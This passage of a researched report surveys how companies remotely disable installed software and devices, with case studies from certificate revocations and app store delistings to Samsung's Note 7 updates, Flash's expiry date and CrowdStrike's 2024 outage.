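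Facebook was also easy for Apple to deal with, because it was a known company whose public apps depended on Apple's approval, and it negotiated instead of trying to bypass the check. Even so, Apple could not disable the research app alone by revoking the certificate, because that stopped every app that relied on it. MacRumors' *Apple Shut Down All of Facebook's Internal Apps When Revoking Enterprise Certificate* (2019) described employees as angry and unable to do their work.

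### How Firefox disabled its own add-ons

Three months later, Mozilla disabled far more software by accident. Its Firefox browser accepts only signed add-ons, which are extra features such as ad blockers. Nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons depended on a single intermediate certificate, which expired just after 01:00 UTC on 4 May 2019. Between 40% and 50% of Firefox users had add-ons, according to Mooney's *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary*, written for Mozilla.

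Mozilla's staff knew when the certificate would expire, but the team in charge of signing thought Firefox ignored expiry dates, because an earlier change had switched off the date check for a different type of certificate (Mozilla, *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result*, 2019). *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019) points out that the expiry didn't have to disable the add-ons. They failed because Firefox compared the certificate's expiry date with the current date. They would have kept working if Firefox had checked only whether the certificate was valid when Mozilla signed the add-on, as Windows does with timestamped programs.

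Firefox rechecked add-ons about every 24 hours, at a different time for each user, so the add-ons failed over the course of a day. About six hours after the expiry, Mozilla sent out an instruction to skip the check. If the checks were spread evenly across the day, roughly a quarter of the browsers in use had disabled their add-ons by then.

Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) describes the repair. Mozilla kept the key needed to issue a new intermediate certificate offline for security, so an engineer had to drive to where it was stored. The first few certificates were not quite right, and each took an hour or two to test. Staff then built an add-on that installed the new certificate and made Firefox check add-ons again, and signed it with the new certificate so that Firefox would accept it. Mozilla released it less than nine hours after learning of the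 problem, and most users had it 6 to 12 hours after that.

The remaining users took much longer to reach. Mozilla sent the repair through a system built for running experiments, which did not reach people who had opted out of data collection, Firefox on Android, or very old versions. Mozilla issued eight versions of the repair add-on and six browser updates, releasing the last fix on 24 May. Some users permanently lost data stored by their add-ons. Every running copy already contained the check that disabled its add-ons, so the failure took about a day without Mozilla sending anything, but the repair took almost three weeks because it had to reach each copy through an update channel.

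Mozilla was better prepared when a root certificate expired on 14 March 2025. It warned users to update to version 128 or a recent long-term release, and its *Update Firefox to prevent add-ons issues from root certificate expiration* says older versions disable their add-ons. An expiry date can thus disable software in copies that no longer receive updates, as long as those copies check the date.

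### Why Secure Boot revocations take years

When a PC starts, its firmware runs a boot loader, a small program that loads the operating system. Malware that takes control at this point runs before most of Windows' defences start. Secure Boot, a feature of the firmware, is meant to prevent this by refusing to run a boot loader without an accepted signature. The firmware keeps a database of certificates it accepts and a revocation database, or DBX, of certificates and individual boot loaders it must reject.

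After fixing a flawed boot loader, the vendor must also add the old versions to the revocation database on every machine. Otherwise, an attacker can install an old version whose signature is still valid. This problem arose with BootHole, a flaw disclosed in 2020 in the GRUB boot loader used by most Linux systems, and with BlackLotus, malware that replaced the Windows boot loader with an older version that had a known flaw. BlackLotus required administrator rights or physical access, so attackers used it mainly to keep control of computers they had already broken into.

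In May 2023 Microsoft released a fix that blocked old boot managers by version number and added others to the revocation database. It left the fix off by default and planned to enforce it in three phases to limit disruption (Microsoft, 2023). According to *Revoking vulnerable Windows boot managers* (SochiOgbuanya, 2024), Microsoft later found several ways around the fix. In April 2024 it moved to revoking the 2011 certificate that all its existing boot managers relied on, much as browser makers had stopped trusting DigiNotar entirely when they could not list every bad certificate.

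Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023), which the company has updated since, sets out four steps for each machine:

1. Add a new 2023 certificate to the database of accepted ones.
2. Install a boot manager signed with the new certificate.
3. Add the 2011 certificate to the revocation database.
4. Store a minimum version number in the firmware. The new boot manager refuses to run if its own number is lower, so Microsoft can retire later versions by raising the minimum.

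A machine that carries out the third step before the first two cannot start Windows, because its firmware rejects the only boot manager it has. Windows' update tools enforce the right order, but an administrator working by hand can get it wrong. Even in the right order, the revocation stops old recovery disks and USB installers from working, and reformatting the disk does not undo the revocation. Later resetting Secure Boot to its factory settings removes the 2023 certificate from the firmware, and the machine will not start until someone repairs it from a USB drive.

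Microsoft also depends on firmware written by many manufacturers, and it cannot test every combination. According to its guidance, virtual machines running on VMware's software with Secure Boot fail to start after the revocation, and some devices fail to process the database updates. Microsoft blocks the changes on several types of machine with known faults, including some from HP and those with Qualcomm firmware. It does not say how many computers have failed to start.

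Microsoft has moved slowly because of these risks. It began asking customers to test the new revocation in April 2024 and to deploy it in July 2024, but the revocation was still optional in late August 2026. Microsoft had not set a date for making it compulsory and had promised at least six months' notice, so the requirement could not begin before late February 2027, nearly four years after the first fix.

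The 2011 Secure Boot certificates have expired. The first expired in June 2026 and the last, used for Windows boot managers, on 19 October, according to Pixel Magazine's *Certificados do Secure Boot expiram hoje, vê já o teu Windows* (2026). Unlike Firefox in 2019, PCs kept working as before. A few days after the last expiry, Maldonado (2026) reported in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* that machines without the 2023 certificates still started.

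However, according to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*, those machines can no longer receive new boot revocations. As with ghost certificates, expiry has left old software running while removing the means of revoking it. In July 2026 Microsoft blocked a Secure Boot update on devices where it was failing, and Collins (2026), in *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked*, reported that some older machines without manufacturer support might never get the new certificate. The certificates that Windows uses to recognise Microsoft's update servers also need replacing, since they expire in May and June 2027.

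### The closer the check, the costlier the mistake

When an ordinary Windows program fails a signature check, Windows shows a warning that users can ignore. On an iPhone, a failed check stops the app from running, and under Secure Boot it can stop the whole computer from starting. Checks closer to execution block more, so a mistake in one also does more damage.

Such mistakes are also harder to reverse. Apple could restore Facebook's certificate from its own side, and Firefox kept running without its add-ons, so it could download the repair. A computer that cannot start cannot download a repair, so somebody has to go to it with a USB drive or change its firmware settings. A licensing check in an AI chip could cause the same problem if failing it disabled the machine that had to download the correction. Microsoft's caution is therefore reasonable, but until a machine's owner applies the revocation,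 an attacker who gains control of that machine can still install an old boot manager that its firmware accepts.

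## What happens to installed copies when an app store removes an app?

When an app store removes an app, it usually only delists it. New users can't download the app, but installed copies keep working. They normally stop getting updates, because those come from the same store. To stop an installed copy from working, the store's owner has to send the device a separate command that either disables the app, so that it stays on the phone but won't open, or deletes it.

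### What a store's owner can do to a device

Apple has been able to disable installed apps since the summer of 2008, when the App Store opened. According to IT Pro's *iPhone has hidden 'kill switch'*, iPhones periodically checked a web address in their firmware for a list of banned apps and disabled any that were installed. The list was empty at the time. Fortune (2008) reported that Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, confirmed the feature that August. He hoped never to use it, but thought that "we would be irresponsible not to have a lever like that".

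Apple's power also extends to apps from other stores. When it announced in January 2024 how it would allow such stores on iPhones, it kept the right to check and sign every app they distribute. If an app turns out to contain known malware after people have installed it, Apple will prevent it from launching, according to MacRumors' *This is How Notarization Will Work for iOS Apps* (2024). Apple can also block updates while leaving the app installed. People who leave the region where Apple permits other stores can keep the apps they installed from those stores, but can update them for only 90 days, according to Apple's *About alternative app distribution*.

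Google can remotely delete and install Android apps. Jon Oberheide, a security researcher, examined the mechanism when Google used it on two of his own apps. His *Remote Kill and Install on Google Android* (2010) describes one remote command that removes an app and another that installs a new one. Browser makers have similar powers over extensions. Firefox regularly rechecks the signatures of installed add-ons, and Mozilla accidentally disabled nearly all of them through this check in 2019. Chrome disables extensions that Google has marked as malware.

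All these commands depend on the company's own software running on the device. Google's command cannot reach an Android phone that lacks Google's store and background services, and most phones in China lack them. A phone that is switched off receives nothing until it reconnects, and an owner skilled enough to take control of the operating system could probably block the command altogether.

### Google's first remote deletions

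Google first used its delete command in June 2010, on two apps that Oberheide had built for research. The apps misrepresented what they did in order to attract downloads, but they had no access to private data. Cannings (2010), writing for Google in *Exercising Our Remote Application Removal Feature*, said that most users had soon uninstalled them because they were practically useless. Oberheide withdrew the apps from the store, and Google then deleted the remaining copies, citing the store's terms of service as its authority. This was an especially easy case for remote deletion because few copies were left and the developer didn't resist.

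The first deletion of real malware came nine months later, according to *Google Targets Android Malware Using Kill Switch* (Claburn, 2011). On the evening of 1 March 2011, Google learned that its store was carrying a group of malicious apps, later known as DroidDream, and delisted them within minutes. Engadget's *Google flips Android kill switch, destroys a batch of malicious apps (update)* (2011) put the total at 58 apps and 260,000 phones. A Google spokesperson told LinuxInsider (*Google Remote-Detonates Dirty Apps, Promises to Do Better*) that 260,000 was the number of people who had downloaded one of the apps. The malware became active only when someone ran the app, and Google did not know how many people had done so.

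Google took much longer to delete the apps than to delist them. *An Update on Android Market Security* (Cannings, 2011) announced on Saturday 5 March that Google was removing the apps from people's phones. For most of the four days in between, the apps were no longer spreading through the store but could still run on phones that already had them.

Deleting the apps did not fully repair the phones either. DroidDream exploited flaws in versions of Android before 2.2.2, and removing the app did not undo the exploit, which could still give the attackers access to data on the phone. Google therefore also remotely installed a program called Android Market Security Tool March 2011 on affected phones to reverse the damage. It told owners to expect an email within 72 hours and another within a day of the repair. On that timetable, the work would have finished about a week after the first report. Cannings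 did not say how many phones were repaired. Repaired phones still had the original flaws, which could only be fixed by changing Android itself. Google was preparing that change with its partners, but until it arrived, another malicious app could have exploited the same flaws.

### Amazon deletes Orwell

Customers reacted badly when Amazon remotely deleted books from their Kindles in 2009. After receiving a demand to withdraw unauthorised editions of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm*, Amazon removed them from its Kindle store, deleted them from the e-readers of almost 2,000 customers and refunded the 99 cents each book had cost, according to InformationWeek's *Amazon Settles Kindle Deletion Lawsuit For $150,000*. eWeek's *Amazon CEO Bezos Apologizes for Orwell Deletion from Kindle* (2009) reported that customers noticed the books were gone around 16 July, at about the same time as the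 refund emails arrived.

Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chief executive, apologised a week later and called the company's solution "stupid" and "thoughtless", according to Retail Customer Experience's *Jeff Bezos apologizes for Kindle/Orwell incident* (2009). A high school student who had written notes in his deleted copy sued Amazon. The company later offered customers either the books again with their notes or $30, but the lawsuit continued. In the settlement, Amazon agreed to pay the student's lawyers $150,000, according to *Amazon settles suit over deleted Orwell books* (2009).

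Amazon also promised not to delete books from customers' devices again, with some exceptions. According to a PC World summary quoted by the privacy news site PogoWasRight, it could still delete a book if a court or regulator ordered it, if the customer agreed or failed to pay, or if deletion was necessary to protect customers from malicious code. The settlement therefore stopped Amazon from using deletion to correct a copyright mistake, but let it keep that power for emergencies. Amazon had apparently had no technical trouble deleting the books. Its mistake was to treat a licensing problem as a good enough reason to delete them from devices that people regarded as their own.

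### How long do harmful apps stay on phones?

If nobody sends a delete command, an installed app stays on a phone until the phone's owner removes it or stops using the phone. *A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps* (Shen, Vervier and Stringhini, 2021) studied how long harmful apps stay installed, using records from a Norton security app on 11.7 million devices between January 2019 and February 2020. It found potentially harmful apps, which range from spyware to programs that show intrusive adverts, on about 3.7 million of the devices. Android does not let a security app delete other apps, so Norton's could only warn the user and record at each later scan whether the harmful app was still there.

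On average, about 20 days passed between the first and last detection of a harmful app on a device (the paper's abstract gives 24). This figure measures time since a warning, not since delisting. Everyone in the sample had chosen to install a security app, and people without one would presumably keep harmful apps longer, since they get no warning.

App families differed greatly from this average. Copies of Koler, which displays fake warnings from the FBI, lasted half an hour on average, and copies of Locker, which locks the screen, lasted about four hours. Copies of Airpush, a family of advertising software, lasted 21 days. One plausible reason, though Shen and colleagues could only speculate, is that people quickly remove an app that makes their phone unusable and ignore warnings about one that doesn't bother them. Some copies lasted much longer, even in the quickly removed families. In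 19 of the 20 most common families, at least one copy survived for more than 400 days of the 416-day study.

Harmful apps also had plenty of time to spread before a store acted. On Google Play, an average of 77 days passed between the first and last recorded installation of a harmful app. This is a minimum, because the researchers could see only installations on devices in their sample. Around 3,500 apps appeared in a second store after they had stopped appearing in the first. In August 2019, one of them reached three of the sampled devices through the phone maker Oppo's store and two through Vivo's. It then moved to Google Play, where it reached 215 devices.

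When owners replaced their phones, the programs that transferred their apps and data sometimes copied harmful apps to the new ones. Samsung's transfer program copied about 14,000 different harmful apps onto 35,557 new devices, where they stayed for 93 days on average, more than four times as long as harmful apps in general. Because the program copies from the old phone or a backup, it can restore an app that the owner could no longer download from a store. Shen and colleagues found that the transfer and backup services of Huawei, OnePlus, Oppo and Xiaomi also copied harmful apps, on a smaller scale.

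iPhones handle this differently. When Apple delisted TikTok and other apps from the same company in the United States in 2025, it told users that installed copies would remain on their devices, but that they could not restore them after moving to a new device, according to the text of the notice published by iClarified. On an iPhone, then, delisting puts a limit on how long an app can last, which is roughly the remaining life of the phone.

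### When an app depends on updates

Blocking updates can drive people away from an app even though it still runs. Apple removed the game Fortnite from its app store in August 2020 in a dispute with its maker, Epic Games. Within weeks, the number of people playing each day on Apple's mobile devices had fallen by more than 60%, according to an Epic court filing reported in *Fortnite users flee after getting caught in Apple dispute* (Kharif, 2020). Epic was fighting Apple in court and had reason to emphasise the damage, but the drop is easy to explain. Installed copies still ran (iDrop News, *Epic Claims Apple's Ban Has Cost It 60% of Fortnite Users*), but they could not get the game's new season without an update.

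How much a blocked update affects an installed app depends on where the app's content comes from. Fortnite needed a new version for each season. TikTok's videos come from its servers, so an old copy of the app can show new videos for as long as the servers accept it. A user satisfied with an app that works entirely offline would lose nothing at first, but would stop receiving security fixes.

### TikTok in India

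India has had TikTok removed from app stores twice, and the first time it took little other action against the app. On 16 April 2019, after a court in Madras ordered a ban, Apple and Google removed TikTok from their Indian stores at the government's request. Global Voices (2019) reported that the ban only prevented downloads, so TikTok's 120 million Indian users could keep using the app. It returned to the stores about a week later. According to AppleInsider, TikTok had gained 88.6 million Indian users in the previous quarter, or almost a million a day. If that rate had continued, TikTok missed out on around 7 million new users during the week.

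The second ban was far more effective. On Monday 29 June 2020, after a deadly clash on the border with China, the government banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps. TikTok then had about 200 million users in India, its largest market, according to The Star's *What happened when India pulled the plug on TikTok* (2024). The app stores removed it, but installed copies kept working at first, Gadgets 360 reported. By 6:40 pm on Tuesday, the app and website had stopped working, according to Scroll.in. Android Police (2020) found that even people who had obtained the app outside the official stores saw only a notice and an empty screen.

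TikTok shut out its own users in India after the government banned the app. Gosain, Singh and colleagues, in *Out in the Open*, tested the banned apps on four internet providers that together serve more than 95% of Indian users and found no sign of blocking on the network. TikTok's app made a normal encrypted connection to TikTok's own server, and the notice about the ban came back over that connection. The government had ordered providers to block the app, according to South China Morning Post's *By forcing internet providers to block Chinese apps*, and many people assumed they had done so. The tests took place after the first days of the ban, so they cannot rule out some early blocking by providers, but they show that the app stayed off without it.

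Gosain and colleagues also found that people who have a copy of a banned app can still use it if the company behind it does not help enforce the ban. By November 2020, India had banned 220 apps, and the stores had delisted them. Sixty no longer existed anywhere. The researchers obtained the other 160 from abroad and installed them on phones in India, where 136 (85%) worked normally.

The other 24 apps blocked Indian users. Most did so by checking whether a user's internet address was Indian, which people could get around by using a VPN to route their traffic through another country. TikTok also checked the country code on the phone's SIM card, so the researchers had to remove the card as well as use a VPN. With these methods, they got all 24 apps working. A few determined people could therefore have kept using TikTok, but only because its servers were still running for users in other countries.

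It is unclear why the companies cooperated so thoroughly. Gosain's *App Servers not ISPs are Blocking App Usage in India* cites anecdotal evidence that they expected the ban to be temporary and wanted the government's permission to return. They kept blocking Indian users after the ban became permanent in January 2021, and some made their checks stricter.

### TikTok in the United States

TikTok shut off its service in the United States for 14 hours in January 2025, then restored it while the app was still delisted, so the effect of the delisting can be separated from that of the shutdown. A law required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app by 19 January or lose access to American app stores and hosting companies. TikTok had 170 million American users, according to Madory, an internet analyst at the network monitoring company Kentik. Fortune reported in *TikTok goes dark for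 US users, disappears from app stores* (2025) that TikTok suspended its own service on the evening of 18 January while Apple and Google delisted the app. Apple's notice ruled out updates as well as downloads, according to MacRumors' *Apple Explains Why It Removed TikTok From the App Store* (2025).

The internet company Cloudflare runs a service that looks up the addresses of websites and apps, so it could see how often American devices tried to reach TikTok and ByteDance's other apps. The table gives its figures for January, taken from Tomé's *The fall and rise of TikTok (traffic)* and CNBC's *TikTok's traffic bounces back despite being pulled off app stores* (2025). Times are US Eastern.

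| Time | State of the service | Lookups compared with before the shutdown |
|---|---|---:|
| 18 January, 22:30 | TikTok suspends its service | down by up to 85% |
| 19 January, 12:30 | TikTok begins restoring it | still near the lowest level |
| 20 January, 01:00 | Returning, app still delisted | 25% lower |
| 20 January, 12:00 | Returning, app still delisted | 12% lower |
| 21 January, 00:00 | Running, app still delisted | 7% lower |
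| 31 January | Running, app still delisted | about 10% lower |

The company's own shutdown accounted for nearly all of the fall. Once the servers were back, almost two weeks of delisting left traffic only about 10% below normal, and the delisting may not explain all of that, since some users had tried rival apps in the meantime. Lookups are an imperfect measure of how many people use an app, because a device can make many or few of them in a session. They are still a better measure than traffic from ByteDance's own network, which stayed about 80% below its earlier level only because TikTok had come back using other companies' servers.

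TikTok returned to the American app stores on 13 February, according to ABC News' *TikTok returns to Apple and Google app stores* (2025), so the delisting had lasted nearly four weeks. The company had already restarted its service after President-elect Donald Trump assured its service providers that they would not face penalties. Installed copies had stayed on people's phones and worked again as soon as the servers were back online, so nobody had to reinstall the app.

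### Is delisting a recall?

In the EU AI Act's terms, delisting an app is a withdrawal. It is a poor substitute for a recall, because installed copies disappear only as people delete the app or replace their devices.

A simple calculation shows roughly how fast installed copies disappear. Suppose a million people have a delisted app, none of them deletes it, and they replace their phones at a steady rate over three years. If the app cannot move to a new phone, as with TikTok on iPhones, a third of the copies disappear each year, and 95% are gone after two years and ten months. If a quarter of owners transfer the app each time they change phones, 250,000 copies remain after three years and 62,500 after six, and reaching 95% takes nearly seven years. Real apps usually decline faster, because people lose interest in them or they stop running on a new version of the operating system. An app that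 people value, and that needs neither updates nor a server, would come closest to these figures.

Stopping installed copies sooner requires a second mechanism, such as the store's delete command, a shutdown of the servers the app depends on, or an update in which the maker disables its own product. If the store blocks updates along with downloads, as Apple did with TikTok, the maker loses its usual way to deliver such an update. A maker planning to disable its app with an update should therefore send it before the store delists the app, or ask the store to stop new downloads but keep delivering updates to existing users.

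## How completely can makers disable their own products over the air?

The maker of a phone, a program or a satellite dish often needs no help from an app store or a certificate authority to disable copies that customers already have. It may already control three means of doing so: the product's update server, the key that signs the updates, and a service the product depends on.

A maker can send an update that cripples the product, for example by preventing a phone's battery from charging, but this stops only the copies that connect and install it. The maker can also withdraw a service, or ask a partner such as a phone network to do so. This affects every copy that uses the service, whatever software it runs, because the provider makes the change on its own equipment. Or the maker can build in an expiry date, so that each copy stops when its clock reaches that date. This doesn't require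 a message to get through on the day, but it works only on copies that received the version containing the date.

### The Samsung Galaxy Note 7

Samsung released the Galaxy Note 7 in August 2016 and soon received reports that its battery overheated and caught fire. It recalled a million phones in the United States in September and offered replacements, but some of those overheated too. On 13 October it extended the recall to all 1.9 million Note 7s in the country. By then Samsung had received 96 US reports of overheating, 13 of burns and 47 of property damage, according to the US regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), in *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents* (2016). Samsung had sold about 3 million Note 7s worldwide, according to its *Our safety promise*.

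Most owners returned their Galaxy Note 7 phones for a refund or another model. For the rest, Samsung used updates to limit how far the battery would charge. The first limit, set at 60% in September, was meant to prevent more fires (Weiss, 2016, *Samsung to Limit Note7 Battery Charges to 60% as Recall Continues*). Later limits were also meant to make the phone inconvenient to keep. In Europe, Samsung applied the 60% limit from 31 October (Android Authority, 2016) and planned to lower it to 30% on 15 December. A Samsung spokesperson said the 60% limit had helped bring in over 90% of European phones, according to TechRadar's *Samsung is restricting Galaxy Note 7 batteries to 30% in Europe*.

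South Korean owners had more choice. In January 2017 Samsung offered them an update that limited charging to 15%, but it could not make them install it, according to Lee's *Samsung tightens Note 7 battery restrictions here* (2017). It was late March before Samsung announced an update that would stop Korean phones charging altogether, so that they worked only while plugged in, according to SamMobile's *Samsung will completely disable Galaxy Note 7 battery charging later this month* (2017).

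Phone networks could block a phone without its owner installing anything. New Zealand's networks agreed to block every Note 7 from 18 November 2016, according to the New Zealand Telecommunications Forum's *Samsung Note 7 Blacklisted by Telecommunications Industry*. A few hundred were still in use there, and The Next Web noted that they would still work offline or over Wi-Fi. They could also still charge, so the block made the phones less useful but their batteries no safer. Australian networks scheduled a similar block for 15 December, according to Android Authority's *Samsung terminating network services for Galaxy Note 7 in Australia* (2016). Samsung Canada (2016) announced that it would limit charging and disable Wi-Fi and Bluetooth from 12 December, three days before Canadian networks cut the phones off.

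In the United States, Samsung announced on 9 December that an update would stop the remaining phones from charging and from working as mobile devices. It would release the update on 19 December and distribute it within 30 days. But the carriers sent updates to their own customers, and Verizon, the largest, refused to send this one. Fortune (2016) reported that Verizon was worried about customers who had no other phone to switch to. A week later, Verizon (2016) said it would send the update after all, but would wait until 5 January so that people could reach their families and the emergency services over the holidays. Fortune (2016) later reported that AT&T had chosen the same date and Sprint had chosen 8 January.

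Verizon's objection was serious. Samsung had received about one American report of overheating for every 20,000 phones, and a customer whose only phone stopped working could not call an ambulance. But a burning phone also endangers people other than the customer who chose to keep it.

The table tracks the recall using Samsung's own figures, some of them reported by Weiss (2016) in November and SamMobile (2016) in December. The last American figure comes from the CPSC's chairman, in *Statement from Chairman Elliot F. Kaye* (Kaye, 2017).

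| Date | Place | Share of phones returned | Source |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 25 October 2016 | Europe | about 67% | Android Authority |
| Early November 2016 | United States | about 85% | Weiss |
| 7 December 2016 | Canada | almost 90% | Samsung Canada |
| 9 December 2016 | United States | over 93% | Samsung |
| 12 December 2016 | South Korea | about 80% | SamMobile |
| 12 December 2016 | Worldwide | about 88% | SamMobile |
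| 10 January 2017 | South Korea | over 95% | Lee |
| 23 January 2017 | Worldwide | over 96% | Samsung |
| 24 January 2017 | United States | 97% | Kaye |
| 24 March 2017 | South Korea | almost 97% | SamMobile |

These figures count only returned phones, so we can't tell how many of the others installed the disabling update. Refunds and publicity had brought in most American phones before Samsung stopped any from charging. Between 9 December and 24 January, the number of unreturned phones in the United States fell from about 133,000 to about 57,000, and the update probably caused some of that drop. South Korea reached nearly the same return rate two months later, although phones there could still charge. The countries differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that disabling the phones did more to speed up the last returns than to increase their number.

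Some phones escaped the update. Pressman (2017) reported in *Thousands of Verizon Customers Won't Turn in Samsung Galaxy Note 7 Phones* that thousands of Verizon customers were still using a Note 7 on 17 January, twelve days after Verizon began sending the update. Their number is better compared with the Note 7s that nobody had returned than with Verizon's 114 million subscribers, of whom Pressman called them a tiny fraction. If there were 5,000 of them, they held nearly 9% of the 57,000 phones still unreturned across the country a week later. Other carriers presumably had customers still using the phone too.

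Verizon then planned to redirect every outgoing call from these phones, except calls to 911, to its customer service line. The exception for 911 addressed Verizon's earlier objection about access to emergency services, and the redirection worked even on phones that had not installed the update. Verizon also said it might bill customers who kept their phones for the full price, which it had already refunded.

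### Adobe Flash's expiry date

Flash Player was a free program that ran videos, games and interactive forms inside web browsers. Attackers often exploited its security flaws. Adobe announced in July 2017 that it would stop supporting Flash at the end of 2020. It blocked Flash content starting on 12 January 2021 because it would no longer fix new flaws.

Adobe had put the block into the versions it released from mid-2020, according to Data Horde, a web preservation group. Once the computer's clock reached midnight at the start of 12 January, Flash replaced any content with an icon that linked to Adobe's notice. A page that was already open kept working until the user reloaded it. The block therefore took effect around the world over about a day, as each time zone reached midnight, and it worked even on computers that were offline. Browser makers added a second barrier by removing support for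 Flash. Apple's Safari had dropped it in September 2020, and Chrome and Firefox were due to follow on 19 and 26 January.

Despite three and a half years' notice, some organisations were unprepared. South Africa's tax authority, SARS, had moved its busiest forms to newer technology, but several others, including those for excise and transfer duties, still needed Flash. In an apology to taxpayers, SARS (2021) admitted that it had read Adobe's announcement and assumed Flash would keep working without support. On 24 January it released its own browser, which could still open the Flash forms (SARS, 2021). SARS says it did not start retiring that browser until 13 December, so a government agency was distributing a way to run Flash for almost eleven months after the expiry date.

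A railway depot in the Chinese city of Dalian lost access to its dispatch system on the morning of 12 January 2021, when Adobe Flash stopped running. TechNode (2021) translated the depot's account, which was later deleted from its social media page. Staff restored an older version of Flash from a backup, and most of the computers were working by 10 pm, but automatic updates then disabled Flash again. It took about 20 hours to get Flash running on every computer. Apple Daily's *As Adobe Flash stops running, so do some railroads in China* (2021) claimed that the city's railways had shut down completely, but the depot said that no trains were affected and that only its newer computers had the problem. Perhaps the older ones were still running a version of Flash without the expiry date.

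In *Impending 12 January flash shutoff* (2021), a thread on Adobe's support forum, an administrator described testing an internal company application by setting a computer's clock past the shutoff date. Flash versions up to 32.0.0.371 still worked. Installing one of them and turning off updates for both Flash and Firefox would keep the application running for the few months needed to replace it.

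Adobe had also provided a legitimate way round the block. A company could list trusted addresses in Flash's settings file, and content from those addresses would still load after the date. The administrator got this working too, with a looser setting that let the trusted content load other files from anywhere. An Adobe employee called it a decent workaround, but warned that an attacker might be able to use it to load malware. Adobe referred businesses that needed Flash for longer to Harman, a company licensed to sell maintained versions. The developers of a separate edition for China released a new version as recently as June 2026. The expiry date ended Flash for ordinary users, who had little reason to resist, but organisations that depended on it had several ways to keep using it.

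### Equipment in the wrong hands

Makers and dealers also use remote locks against thieves. Russian forces captured the Ukrainian city of Melitopol in the spring of 2022 and took 27 farm machines, worth almost $5 million, from Agrotek, a John Deere dealer. They moved some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya, but then found that the machines had been locked remotely, according to a CNN report carried by CTV News. The owners tracked the machines by satellite to the village of Zakhan Yurt, according to the trade magazine Farm Equipment.

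CNN's account of the lock came from an unnamed Ukrainian businessman. According to DW, Väderstad, the Swedish manufacturer of some of the machines, commented on the dealer's Facebook posts about the thefts and also said the machines had been locked remotely. Farm Equipment credited the dealer with locking them. But Reichenberger (2022), in *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted*, wrote that the lock disabled only some of the equipment, so the share that stopped working is uncertain. The time between the theft and the lock is also uncertain. The businessman told CNN that the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia to bypass the locks, and that they could still make some money by selling the harvesters for parts.

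SpaceX can disable a Starlink dish without locking it, by refusing to serve it, because the dish is useless without the company's satellites. In October 2025 the company said it had disabled more than 2,500 dishes near suspected scam centres in Myanmar, where Starlink has no licence and criminal gangs force trafficked workers to defraud people online. *Wired* had reported on the compounds' use of Starlink in February 2025.

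The figure of 2,500 comes from SpaceX. Photographs by the news agency AFP showed dishes on the compounds' roofs, and Myanmar's army said it had seized 30 in a raid the same week. This is good evidence that the gangs were using Starlink, but it doesn't confirm how many dishes SpaceX cut off. Without a total for the area, we can't tell whether 2,500 was nearly all of the gangs' dishes or a small part of them. Some could also have belonged to the gangs' neighbours.

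The problem was harder in Ukraine, because both armies were using Starlink there and Russia got its dishes through intermediaries. In early February 2026, after Russian forces had begun mounting dishes on attack drones, SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry introduced a list of approved dishes, and unregistered dishes in Ukraine lost their connection. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, said that the Russian dishes had stopped working, and complaints from Russian military bloggers confirmed it. Some Ukrainian units that had not registered their dishes in time were also cut off.

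In Myanmar, SpaceX had to identify a dish before disabling it, so any dish it overlooked kept working. The service in Ukraine was fail-closed, meaning that a dish stopped working unless it had been identified. Honest users, some of whom were fighting a war, therefore had to prove that their dishes were legitimate by registering them. Registration also cannot prevent an unauthorized user from later obtaining an approved dish.

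### CrowdStrike's accidental shutdown

A faulty update in July 2024 showed how quickly a company can disable computers when it gives no warning and makes no exceptions. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike, which sells security software to businesses and public bodies, released a small data file that specified which threats its software should look for. The file made the software try to read memory it had no access to. Because the software ran in the core of Windows, the error crashed entire computers, and most crashed again each time they restarted.

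CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total, but these included many at airlines, banks and hospitals.

The file spread so quickly because nobody had to approve it and CrowdStrike sent it to everyone at once instead of trying it on a small group first. Customers could delay new versions of CrowdStrike's program, but not these data files. Computers that were off or disconnected for those 78 minutes were unaffected. A deliberate order would still have reached them, because the company could have left it on its server until they reconnected.

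Repair was much slower, because somebody usually had to start each computer in a recovery mode and delete the file, often after finding a long key to unlock an encrypted disk. Some computers recovered after repeated restarts because they downloaded the corrected file before crashing again. CrowdStrike said that 97% of its Windows installations were back online by 25 July and about 99% by 29 July. Those percentages include computers that had never crashed, so the recovery rate among crashed computers may have been lower.

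The incident is strong evidence that a maker could deliver a deliberate shutdown, but a poor test of whether customers could resist one, since no customer was expecting the file or trying to keep it out. It also shows how much owners can undo. The fault was about as disabling as a remote instruction can be without destroying hardware, yet people with physical access to the machines reversed nearly all of it within ten days.

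### Kaspersky replaces its own product

Two months later, another security company, the Russian firm Kaspersky, removed its own software from customers' computers. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, had banned Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States and from updating existing copies after 29 September. The ban did not require anyone to uninstall the program, but without updates it would have become steadily worse at recognising malware while keeping its extensive access to the computer.

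Kaspersky arranged to transfer its American customers, about a million people, to UltraAV, a product of the American company Pango. On 19 September it sent an update that removed its own program from Windows computers and installed UltraAV. An antivirus program already has permission to install and delete software, so Kaspersky could do this without asking users again.

The company had emailed customers about the move, but many said they had not understood that another company's program would be installed on their computers without their agreement. Some took it for malware. Others uninstalled UltraAV and reported that it came back when they restarted. The replacement was automatic only on Windows, and people with Macs or phones had to make the change themselves. The figure of a million therefore counts the customers Kaspersky had to move, which is probably different from the number of computers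 that lost its program.

### Where the time goes, and which copies escape

Delivering the instruction seldom accounted for most of the delay. Samsung released the update that stopped Note 7 phones from charging 67 days after the full American recall, then allowed 30 days for distribution. Kaspersky sent its replacement 91 days after the government announced the ban. Both companies spent most of the interval negotiating with partners and warning customers. CrowdStrike, which disabled machines by accident, did neither, and its update took minutes.

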